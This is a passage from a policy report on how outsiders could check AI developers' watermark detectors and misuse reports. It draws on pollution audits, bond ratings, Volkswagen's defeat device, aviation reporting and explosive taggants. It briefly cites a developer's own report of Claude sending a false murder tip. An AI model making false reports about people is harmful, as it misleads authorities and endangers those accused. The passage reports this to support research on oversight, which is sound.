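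These are strong reasons to withhold transcripts, names and some detection methods. If officials need such details, developers can supply them in confidence, as pilots do through confidential reporting schemes. Totals are much less sensitive. In September, Anthropic reported that it had searched 481 million transcripts, and this exposed no one. Most of those transcripts came from tests and training, but a total for customers' conversations would not identify anyone either if the categories were broad enough.

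Sampling intrudes more on privacy when misuse is rare. CCDH could learn a lot from 20,000 images because most were sexualised, and the images were already public. If one private conversation in 100,000 involved planning a fraud, a random sample of 20,000 would probably contain none, and reviewers would have to read about 10 million to find 100 cases. Developers have to use software to find misuse that rare, so outsiders need to know how much the software misses.

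A developer can estimate what share of misuse its software detects without reading any more private messages. It can plant invented fraudsters' conversations among the real ones and count how many the software flags. The invented cases may be easier to catch than real offenders, so the result would be a rough guide. Publishing a low detection rate might encourage some offenders, but it would not show them how to avoid being caught. It would also help readers interpret the number of banned accounts.

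## Statistical studies of self-reporting and paid auditors in other industries

AI developers mostly test their own detectors and decide which cases of misuse to make public, so outsiders have little data on how honestly they do either. Factories and bond issuers have worked under similar arrangements for decades, and economists have measured some of the results. A trial in India changed who chose and paid pollution auditors. A study of American bonds compared ratings before and after an agency began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. Research on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed companies that had reported their own violations.

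### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays a certified auditor, who visits three times a year to measure its pollution. The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certificate if they filed false reports.

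In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that third-party audits of polluting plants worked badly. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors were apparently reporting readings they had never taken.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts:

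- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, so the plant no longer controlled the payment.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

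Late in the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The table shows the share of dust readings from boiler chimneys that fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it), which indicates what auditors had been doing.

| | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
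| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while 59% exceeded it in the re-checks. Auditors favoured readings just under the limit, probably because these attract less suspicion than very low ones.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About 44% of the re-checks under the ordinary system were over the limit, so auditors had passed roughly two in three of the readings that should have failed, compared with about one in seven under the reformed system.

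Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement, because 15 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Over the whole trial, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. A smaller comparison within firms, which also adjusts for the pollution levels found in re-checks, shows a difference in the same direction, but it isn't statistically significant.

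About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the reformed group, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

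The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. When the regulator acted against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, it threatened closure or cut off their utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. More accurate audits therefore seem to have changed the plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them.

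The trial can't separate the effect of payment from that of the re-checks, because every reformed plant received the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone, but they offer some weaker evidence. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants and the earlier trend, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors also reported more accurately at ordinary plants if engineers had recently re-checked one of their clients.

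The parts of the reform also probably depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency even with re-checks. Copying only the central fund might therefore achieve very little of the 80% improvement.

The researchers tentatively put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the engineers doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

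### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A bond rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while its competitor Standard and Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this difference in timing to test whether S&P gave higher ratings once borrowers were its customers.

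The study compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both agencies equally. For example, if the economy had improved and both had raised their ratings by the same amount, the gap between them would not have changed.

While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. According to Jiang and colleagues, the average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. These figures imply an average bond of around $50 million, and the issuer saved the money every year until the bond matured.

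S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's standards would probably have affected other bonds too, so this pattern is the best evidence that fees influenced the ratings.

The earlier, lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate. Jiang and colleagues used Moody's as a benchmark, which charged issuers throughout the period. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) tested ratings against actual defaults and found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely predictors once issuers paid them. The paper argues that the higher ratings found by Jiang and colleagues are consistent with more informative ratings. An issuer that pays for a rating may be more willing to show the agency its private plans and accounts, and a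 company with a doubtful reputation may have the most to gain from doing so.

Both interpretations could be partly right. An agency with better information can make smaller mistakes overall and still be slightly biased towards its customers. The data on S&P's switch can't easily separate the two effects, because the agency's customers and its sources of information may have changed at the same time.

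Soon afterwards, in 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave selected agencies more market power by raising barriers to new competitors and relying more heavily on ratings in its regulations. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* found that companies rated Baa, the lowest grade above "speculative", were 19% more likely to fall into the speculative range later if they had received the rating after the change. If the rules affected Moody's and S&P equally, they can't explain why the gap between the two closed. But the finding is evidence that an agency can become lenient for reasons other than who pays it.

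Later comparisons don't consistently favour investor-paid ratings. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Some investors want these bonds but face rules that make low-rated ones expensive to hold, so they, like issuers, benefit from generous ratings.

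There is still evidence of a bias towards issuers. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies and found a wider gap between the ratings where the agency paid by issuers probably had more business at stake. Investors seem to know about the problem. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demand a higher return when the rating an issuer paid for is more favorable than the one investors paid for. Investors can adjust for the bias because they have a second rating to compare.

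### Companies that report their own violations

The EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that monitor their own compliance and disclose the violations they find. If these companies really were more trustworthy, inspectors could spend much less time on them and more on other companies.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) reviews earlier research on voluntary programmes and reports that most studies found little connection between self-regulation and measurable improvement. Toffel and Short think many programmes are too easy to join. The EPA's WasteWise programme, for instance, was free and let companies set their own goals, so a company that intended to do almost nothing could join as easily as a serious one.

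Disclosing a violation costs more, because the company has to look for breaches and then admit them to the agency that can punish it. Suppose lighter inspection is worth 20 to any company, and disclosure costs a careful company 10 and a careless one 40, because the careless one has more to confess and repair. Only careful companies will disclose, so the regulator can safely inspect them less. If the regulator makes the programme so easy that the costs fall to 5 and 15, both kinds will disclose, and the regulator can't tell them apart.

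Toffel and Short tested whether disclosure signalled effective self-policing among facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. On average, after facilities committed to self-policing, they had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less.

Both effects were strong among facilities with clean compliance records. Among those with poor records, Toffel and Short found no significant improvement and no significant reduction in inspections. Regulators therefore appear to have relaxed scrutiny of the right facilities, but self-reporting by a facility with a poor record was not a reliable sign that it would improve.

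The later published version (Toffel and Short, 2011) is more positive about disclosers as a group. Toffel and Short found that disclosers improved both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance, "suggesting that the enforcement relief they received was warranted". This is the strongest evidence for self-reporting. It covers companies' later conduct as well as their promises, and it goes against most earlier research on voluntary programmes.

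Compliance is hard to measure when inspectors visit less often, because fewer visits usually uncover fewer breaches. The fall in abnormal pollution events does not have this problem, so it is the more persuasive result.

The companies chose whether to disclose, which limits what the studies can show about cause and effect. A plant that has just hired a good environmental manager might disclose its past violations and cut its pollution in the same year, but it might have cut its pollution just as much without disclosing. This limitation matters much more to a legislature that hopes to improve companies' conduct by encouraging them to report than to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors. The regulator can still use disclosure to identify plants that are likely to behave well.

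Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found no significant effect of environmental auditing on long-term compliance with hazardous waste law in Michigan. They studied internal audits and a different kind of pollution, so their result isn't a direct contradiction, but it weakens the assumption that companies that check themselves will improve everywhere.

Researchers also disagree about what prompts companies to disclose. In other work on the Audit Policy, Short and Toffel found that regulators had to devote substantial enforcement resources to get companies to take part. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory, in which people report themselves because they might otherwise be caught. Another study of the policy found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions increased its use.

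That study also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that they used it more for breaches of reporting requirements than for serious emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) similarly suggest that companies do not report significant violations under the policy because it offers them too little in return. A company's disclosures may therefore be useful evidence of how it is run but a poor guide to its worst violations.

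### Which conditions carry over to AI detection

Gujarat's ordinary audit system required plants to hire a separate, certified firm, whereas signatories of the EU Code may use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. Even with this outside involvement, Gujarat's auditors passed most of the readings that should have failed.

The engineers in Gujarat could take a sample at a plant's outlet using the same technology as the auditor. Someone testing a watermark can prepare samples too, for example by generating 1,000 essays with Claude and collecting 1,000 that people wrote before chatbots existed. But they can't check the samples for the watermark without the key or the developer's detector, so re-checks like Gujarat's can't begin until the developer agrees or a regulator demands access.

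Once a tester has access, re-checking a detector should be easier than re-checking a factory. Pollution changes from day to day, and the typical re-check in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit. A text stays the same, so the same version of a detector with the same key should produce the same result each time.

The re-checks also need to be unannounced. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day, but they didn't know when the engineers would come. A developer that receives 1,000 old essays in one batch will probably realise it is being tested. A regulator could instead send the essays in small numbers, mixed in with approved users' ordinary requests.

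But an accurate test may not change a developer's behaviour much. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they had exceeded a numerical limit and faced losing their power supply. The EU Code sets no such limit for detectors, so an honest report of poor results wouldn't automatically establish a violation. Bad publicity might have some effect, but the Gujarat trial didn't test that.

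The bond studies suggest that it matters who pays the tester, but that changing who pays isn't enough. An agency can rate a bond from public accounts if the issuer refuses to cooperate, but nobody can measure a secret watermark's error rates from public information. A tester paid by the developer might get fuller access and produce more accurate figures, but with some bias in the developer's favour. A tester paid by schools or publishers could have its own bias, for instance if its clients had already bought a competing detector. If testers had a legal right of access, they would have less need to give up independence to get information.

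Bad ratings also tend to be discovered, because a company eventually defaults or repays its debt. A false watermark detection may never be, since a wrongly accused student usually cannot prove conclusively that they wrote the essay. Investors can compare ratings from several agencies, but people assessing a text watermark often have only the developer's own figure. They have good reason to be cautious about that figure, but little basis for deciding how much to adjust it.

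The Audit Policy research gives regulators some reason to trust developers that disclose embarrassing failures. Anthropic's report of Claude's false murder tip was a costly signal in Toffel and Short's sense, because a company that wanted only to look careful could have kept quiet. A developer's self-measured, favourable error rate is much weaker evidence of care, since a careless developer can publish one too.

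The companies in the EPA research disclosed their violations to an agency that also inspected them, and the early results were good only for facilities with clean compliance records. AI developers don't yet have such a record, because the EU's marking duty applies only from August 2026. Regulators would have to create one by testing detectors themselves before they could judge which developers' disclosures justify fewer checks.

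## Case histories from car emissions, aviation, explosives and guns

Individual cases can help explain how a company evades a test and what persuades people to admit mistakes. Statistical studies of auditors and rating agencies measure bias across many firms but reveal little about either. Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass an official emissions test. American pilots report their errors to an agency that can't punish them. Makers of explosives and handguns resisted laws that would have required traceable marks in their products.

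This section uses these cases because they are well documented and resemble decisions that AI developers face. They are not a random sample. Famous failures are over-represented, because a carmaker whose engines are as clean on the road as in the laboratory attracts little attention, and undiscovered cheating leaves no record. The cases can therefore show what is possible, but they cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

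### Volkswagen and the official emissions test

American regulators approve a new car partly on its emissions in a laboratory test, where it runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected this test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants.

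The researchers who exposed the problem had expected to find clean cars. Measurements in Europe had shown that diesel cars emitted high levels of nitrogen oxides on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, wanted to test diesels sold in the United States to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University, which ran the tests between March and May 2013.

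The team fitted three cars with portable equipment that analysed their exhaust on the road. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes set routes through varied Californian driving conditions, plus a trip of nearly 4,000 km in one car, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested in a laboratory at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, so the team could compare each car's results in the laboratory and on the road.

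One Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit on the road by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The project award was only about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). Volkswagen had installed the software in nearly half a million American cars (Yacobucci, 2015).

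*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), submitted in May 2014, showed a gap between emissions on the road and in the laboratory but did not explain it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall. Regulators retested the cars, found that the problem remained, and made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California regulator that they had used a "defeat device". Outside measurements had prompted the inquiry, but it took a threat to new-car sales to get the company to admit the cause.

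Europe was already planning to test cars on the road before the Volkswagen scandal, though the scandal may have sped up the reform. In October 2014, the ICCT (2014) published road-test results for 15 diesel cars, covering 97 trips and more than 6,400 km. Almost all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was adding a road test to the approval process. From September 2017, new car models in the EU had to pass on the road as well as in the laboratory, but at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

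The case suggests that watermark testers should collect the text ordinary users receive, rather than samples the developer prepares. No public evidence shows that an AI developer has rigged a watermark test, but a result can mislead without fraud. A developer could test its watermark without speculative decoding, which weakened detection in Meta's experiments, and then use speculative decoding to serve users. The official detection rate would be accurate for the test but far too high for the text users receive.

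Outsiders would find this harder to discover than the team that tested Volkswagen's cars did. Anyone with the right equipment can measure exhaust emissions, but outsiders cannot measure a secret watermark.

### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). The crew told their company, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

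The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the programme had received no reports after six months. Pilots would have been reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Their union told the FAA that "if you want a system, you cannot be the recipient of the information", and proposed that reports go to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, while the FAA pays for it and grants immunity to pilots who report.

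The system protects people who file reports. NASA keeps reports confidential and removes identifying details, and a federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) forbids the FAA from using the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA also offers limited immunity for violations it learns of from another source. A pilot who broke a rule by mistake and reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record a violation. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

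Air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report too. By 2017 the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports in 41 years, including 91,970 in 2016, according to NASA (2017). NASA had used them to issue more than 6,350 alerts about hazards. The contrast with the FAA's empty programme suggests that people care a lot about who receives their reports. But James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, also insisted on strong immunity for the new system, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from NASA's independence.

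The number of reports can't show how often mistakes happen, because people choose whether to report. Immunity also gives pilots more reason to report errors that the FAA is likely to discover anyway. Suppose pilots make 100 errors that a controller notices and 400 that nobody else notices, and they report 80% of the noticed errors and 10% of the others. NASA would receive 80 reports of noticed errors and 40 of unnoticed ones, so noticed errors would make up two-thirds of the reports but only a fifth of all errors. If a publicity campaign then persuaded pilots to report 20% of the unnoticed errors, the number of reports would rise by a third with no change in safety.

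An online reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that the reports are not a statistically valid dataset, though people have often treated them as one. They are most useful for showing that a hazard exists. A single report of a confusing instruction near Dulles could have justified a warning, whether one crew in 100 or one in 10,000 misunderstood the instruction.

For AI, the case suggests that people may admit more if the recipient can't punish them. An engineer who knows that a watermark fails in a popular product might be more willing to tell an independent body than a regulator that can fine the company. Other arrangements can work too, since companies do disclose violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which also inspects them.

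Confidentiality would be harder to maintain in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few large developers watermark text, so a description of a fault might identify the company and even the team. The FAA's immunity covers honest mistakes, whereas a decision to weaken a watermark or close a detector is usually deliberate. Pilots also have a further reason to report hazards, because they could die in the next crash, while a missed watermark doesn't put a developer's staff in comparable danger.

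### Taggants in American explosives

A taggant is an additive that makes a product traceable. The best-tested kind for explosives is a microscopic plastic chip, developed by 3M, with coloured layers that form a code. The maker mixes the chips into a batch of explosives. After a bombing, investigators can recover surviving chips with a magnet and ultraviolet light, read the code under a microscope, and use sales records to list the last legal buyers. As with a text watermark used against misuse, the maker has to add something to its product that mainly helps others trace its customers.

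In the late 1970s, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) sponsored a trial in which four companies added taggant chips to 6.4 million pounds of explosives, according to the National Academies' *History of Taggant Research and Use*. Miners and blasting crews used the tagged explosives in their normal work. A Senate bill would have made taggants compulsory. Explosives makers objected that the bill was premature and that taggants might be dangerous, would be extremely expensive and would do little to help the police.

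The Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's research agency, examined these objections at Congress's request in *Taggants in Explosives* (1980). A National Research Council committee of outside experts examined them again in *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998).

| Makers' objection | Office of Technology Assessment, 1980 | National Research Council, 1998 |
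|---|---|---|
| Taggants are unsafe | Upheld for one smokeless powder and one booster explosive; no sign of a problem in dynamite, gels or black powder | Upheld for some TNT products until further tests; no problems in Swiss use |
| They cost too much | Rejected for a limited programme; upheld for a very broad one | Upheld at the level of bombing at that time |
| They won't help the police | Rejected for most bombers; uncertain for the most skilled | Mostly rejected: they could be an additional tool |
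| A mandate is premature | Upheld: development and testing were incomplete | Upheld: only the 3M chip had extensive testing |

Much of the argument about cost was about which explosives the law would cover. The makers read the bill as including blasting agents, cheap mixtures of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil that mines use in enormous quantities, but the ATF planned to leave these out. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that its main version of the programme, without blasting agents, would cost $45 million a year, including machines at airports and other sites to detect a second kind of taggant. The broadest version, which added blasting agents, many more codes and more machines, would have cost $268 million. The makers were therefore right about the cost of the bill as they read it, but wrong about the cost of the programme the ATF planned.

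Prices in the 1998 review show why coverage mattered. The finest 3M chips cost about 16 cents per pound of explosive, which added 11% to the price of a dynamite that sold for $1.50 a pound but more than doubled the price of a blasting agent that sold for 15 cents a pound.

Experts disagreed about whether bombers would evade the tagging. Explosives experts expected them to switch to untagged materials or remove the chips. Police and terrorism specialists thought most wouldn't bother, and the Office of Technology Assessment agreed. The debate on text watermarks includes the same disagreement, because a determined student can defeat a watermark but a lazy one probably won't.

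The ATF said that trained investigators could read the chips at the scene, but the Office of Technology Assessment's review found that they might well need a laboratory. A government agency that promotes a mark can also have a conflict of interest. The review said that the Treasury, the ATF's parent department, might be the wrong body to decide when taggants were ready, because the ATF had helped to develop them.

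Safety was the hardest question to resolve. In 1979 an explosion hit an Arkansas plant that made booster explosives, and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit blamed taggants. The defence denied this, and the parties settled out of court. Nearly 20 years later, the National Research Council still lacked enough information to determine whether the explosives had contained taggants.

Congress didn't make taggants compulsory, and it stopped funding the ATF's research. This may be one reason why so few kinds of taggant had been seriously tested by 1998. If nobody funds a technology's development, opponents can correctly object for decades that it is immature. The National Research Council called for more research and advised against compulsory taggants for the time being, partly because they would help in so few cases. According to the ATF's *Study of Marking, Rendering Inert, and Licensing of Explosive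 Materials*, commercial high explosives were involved in only 126 of 14,282 bombings and attempted bombings from 1992 to 1996.

The makers had an obvious financial interest in their objections, but several were at least partly right. A regulator therefore shouldn't dismiss a developer's technical objections to opening its text detector just because the developer benefits from keeping it closed. People who neither sell nor promote the watermark should test each objection separately. The comparison is weaker on safety, since a text watermark can't make a product explode, and on quality, since Google's live test found no measurable loss.

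### Switzerland's experience with taggants

Switzerland has required taggants in explosives made for blasting since 1980. In 2006 it was still the only country with such a law, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest*. The law also introduced licences, compulsory training and secure storage, so the effect of the taggants is hard to isolate.

At first, makers had to use a different code for each type of explosive. The National Research Council's *Summary of European Site Visit* (1998) reports that they couldn't do this accurately and often ended up with two codes in one product. After two years, regulators allowed each maker to use one code for everything it produced over about six months. That code identifies the maker and the period, but can leave the police with a long list of possible buyers. Regulators had accepted a valid technical objection and kept the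 marking system in a less informative form.

A police laboratory in Zurich checks the taggants, or coded chips, that Swiss makers put in their explosives. Whenever a maker changes its code, it sends samples to the laboratory, which compares the chips with the maker's records. The laboratory can do this because anyone with a microscope and a list of codes can read the chips. Officials told the ATF that in about 10,000 samples they could recall only one with no taggants.

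Taggants raised the price of Swiss explosives by about 10%, and the authorities knew of no accident that taggants had caused. This is good evidence against a general claim that taggants are dangerous, but Swiss makers produced a much narrower range of explosives than American makers did.

Between 1984 and 1994, Swiss police found taggants after 63 bomb attacks and solved 28 of them, or 44%. They solved 31 of the 191 attacks without taggants, or 16%. If the taggants explained the whole difference, they helped to solve about 18 extra cases. The true number is probably lower, because blasting explosives come from a licensed trade with sales records, which would help investigators even without taggants. Many of the other bombs contained firework mixtures or sporting gunpowder, which are easier to buy without leaving a trace.

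Swiss officials did not claim cause and effect. They told the ATF that taggants had been used in about 15 prosecutions by 1996, always alongside other evidence, and had never directly identified an offender. A text watermark can't identify an offender either.

The ATF concluded that the Swiss system worked reasonably well but would be hard to adopt in the United States. American makers produced about 5 billion pounds of explosives a year, compared with 6 to 11 million pounds in Switzerland. Many American makers also ran their production lines continuously, so chips from one batch would get into the next.

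### Microstamping in California

A microstamping pistol has tiny characters engraved on an internal part, usually the firing pin, which stamps them onto each cartridge case as the gun fires. Police who find a case at a crime scene can identify the pistol without having it. In 2007 California passed a law that required microstamping in new models of semi-automatic pistol. The requirement could not take effect until the state certified that the technology was available without patent restrictions, which it did in May 2013.

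Gun makers responded by not making microstamping pistols. They could wait because the law let them keep selling models that California had already approved. The state later tried to phase out older designs with a rule that, according to a California Senate analysis, removes three of them from the approved list for each new pistol added. The rule had no effect as long as nobody submitted a new pistol.

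In March 2023 a federal judge blocked the microstamping requirement. That September, California enacted *Senate Bill No. 452* (California Legislature, 2023), which removed microstamping from the rules for approving new models and gave it a separate timetable. The state first had to investigate whether the technology worked, and then whether it was commercially available. According to the gun blog CAT Outdoors, California declared microstamping viable in July 2025 and has until 1 July 2027 to decide whether makers can buy the parts at reasonable prices.

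If the state decides that they can, dealers won't be able to sell uncertified semi-automatic pistols that makers produce or deliver to them from 1 January 2028. Older designs will lose the exemption that made it easy for makers to wait. Edwards (2026), in *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?*, reported on a gun-rights site in August that the programme still faced delays and challenges. Even if the programme meets the 2028 date, it will begin more than 20 years after the original law.

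The gun makers' trade association had long argued that microstamping wasn't "ready for prime time". In *California finds microstamping viable*, Smoking Gun, a campaign that supports the law, quotes the state's finding that engraved firing pins regularly leave legible marks, even after repeated firing. That finding contradicts the claim that the stamps can't work, although it comes from the state department that has to carry out the law. CAT Outdoors reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, acknowledged positive studies from California and New Jersey but also described weaknesses in the technology. Reviewers have therefore answered the objection about legibility more fully than those about evasion and price.

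Unlike California's first law, the EU's marking duty also covers AI systems that were already on the market, so a developer can't avoid it by continuing to sell an old model. That would probably have been a poor strategy in AI anyway. Although a pistol design can sell for decades, a chatbot that didn't change for ten years would lose most of its users, even if it left their text unmarked.

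## Designs for detection that the developer does not control

Swiss police can read the code on an explosive's taggant with a microscope and a list, without asking the manufacturer. Nobody can check text from Claude or ChatGPT that way, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their keys secret. Some proposals would require the developer to supply a better detector, while others need almost nothing from the developer. The table lists the proposals from least to most independent of the developer.

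| Design | Who holds the key | Who runs the check | What exists for text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector as a condition of release | Developer | Anyone, with the developer's tool | EU law adopted part of the idea | The developer still controls the tool |
| Outside test of the developer's detector | Developer | Independent tester | Tests of commercial forensic detectors | Results go out of date |
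| Shared query service | Each developer | Each developer, at the service's request | An EU duty from February 2027 | False positives add up |
| Keys deposited with a trusted body | Developer and the body | The body | No known system | One theft could expose many keys |
| Several designated detectors | Each detector has its own | Organisations the developer chooses | Published design | Needs long, unedited text |
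| Publicly verifiable watermark | Developer signs; the checking key is public | Anyone | Published designs | Needs long, unedited text |
| In-context watermark | Teacher or conference | Teacher or conference | Used by a large conference in 2026 | Easy to evade |
| Forensic detector | No key | Vendor, for anyone who pays | Commercial products | Misses new models and disguised text |

### A working detector as a condition of release

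In July 2023, Knott, Pedreschi and 14 colleagues proposed in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* that no company should release a new state-of-the-art model until it had shown that it could reliably detect the model's output. The developer could use a watermark, a classifier or a search of its logs. It would have to offer the detector free to the public, with safeguards such as a limit on the number of queries. The researchers wrote for a project of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, but gave their personal opinions, not the Partnership's position.

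OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was a partial precedent for the proposal. During the release, OpenAI and its partners studied how well software could recognise the model's writing. Accuracy was about 95% for texts of around 200 words, but as low as 74% for versions of the model that the testers had adapted to a particular subject. OpenAI never formally made detection a condition of release, and it didn't repeat the staged process for GPT-3 or later models.

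A year later, in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) wrote that the proposal had influenced new rules in the EU and the United States. They were judging their own influence, and the European Parliament had already voted for a transparency duty on generative models in June 2023, a month before the proposal came out. But in the proposal they had criticised the Parliament's text as imprecise and asked for an explicit mention of reliable detection. The final AI Act requires detectable output and reliable methods, so the proposal may have affected the wording.

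Its two strictest demands did not become law. Article 50(2) doesn't require a company to prove that its detector works before release, and the EU Code lets developers keep text detectors from the public. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked officials for a report and guidance on labelling and detection. Those provisions put no legal duty on companies, and President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

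A release condition would give a regulator influence when the developer most wants its approval. Volkswagen admitted using a defeat device only after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its new models. The condition would still achieve little if the developer chose its own test. Knott and colleagues did not specify how accurate a detector would have to be.

### Outside tests of a developer's detector

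The developer gives up the least control if it keeps the key but someone else measures the detector's errors. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Anthropic's or OpenAI's deployed text detector. Economists have tested commercial forensic detectors this way, and their method would also apply to the developers' own detectors.

BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago, describes how Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared four detectors on 1,992 passages. In their method, an institution first sets a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept, such as 0.5%. The tester then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet that cap and measures how much machine text the detector catches, so a vendor can't score well by flagging everything. At a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still detected machine text effectively.

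To apply the same method to a watermark, a tester would need the detector's scores as well as its yes-or-no results. Public access to the scores would help forgers, but a developer could share the scores confidentially with one laboratory. The test need not be large. If the detector flagged none of 600 human texts, the tester could be about 95% confident that its false positive rate was below 0.5% for texts of that kind. The tester would need another 600 texts for each additional language or subject.

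Chicago Booth reports that the researchers recommend regular audits, because detectors and models both change. Watermarks need audits too, because a new model may put more probability on a single next word than the old one did. The same key can then influence fewer word choices, and the detection rate falls although the detector hasn't changed.

### One query to every developer

Knott and colleagues expected in 2023 that people would want a single service that combined many developers' detectors, and asked who would run it. A teacher would submit an essay once, and the service would send it to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others, then collect the results. Each developer would still hold its key and run its check. The service would save the teacher time and show that no participating detector had been left out, but it couldn't detect a drop in any detector's accuracy.

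It would also wrongly flag more human texts unless somebody adjusted the thresholds. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them flags a given human text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

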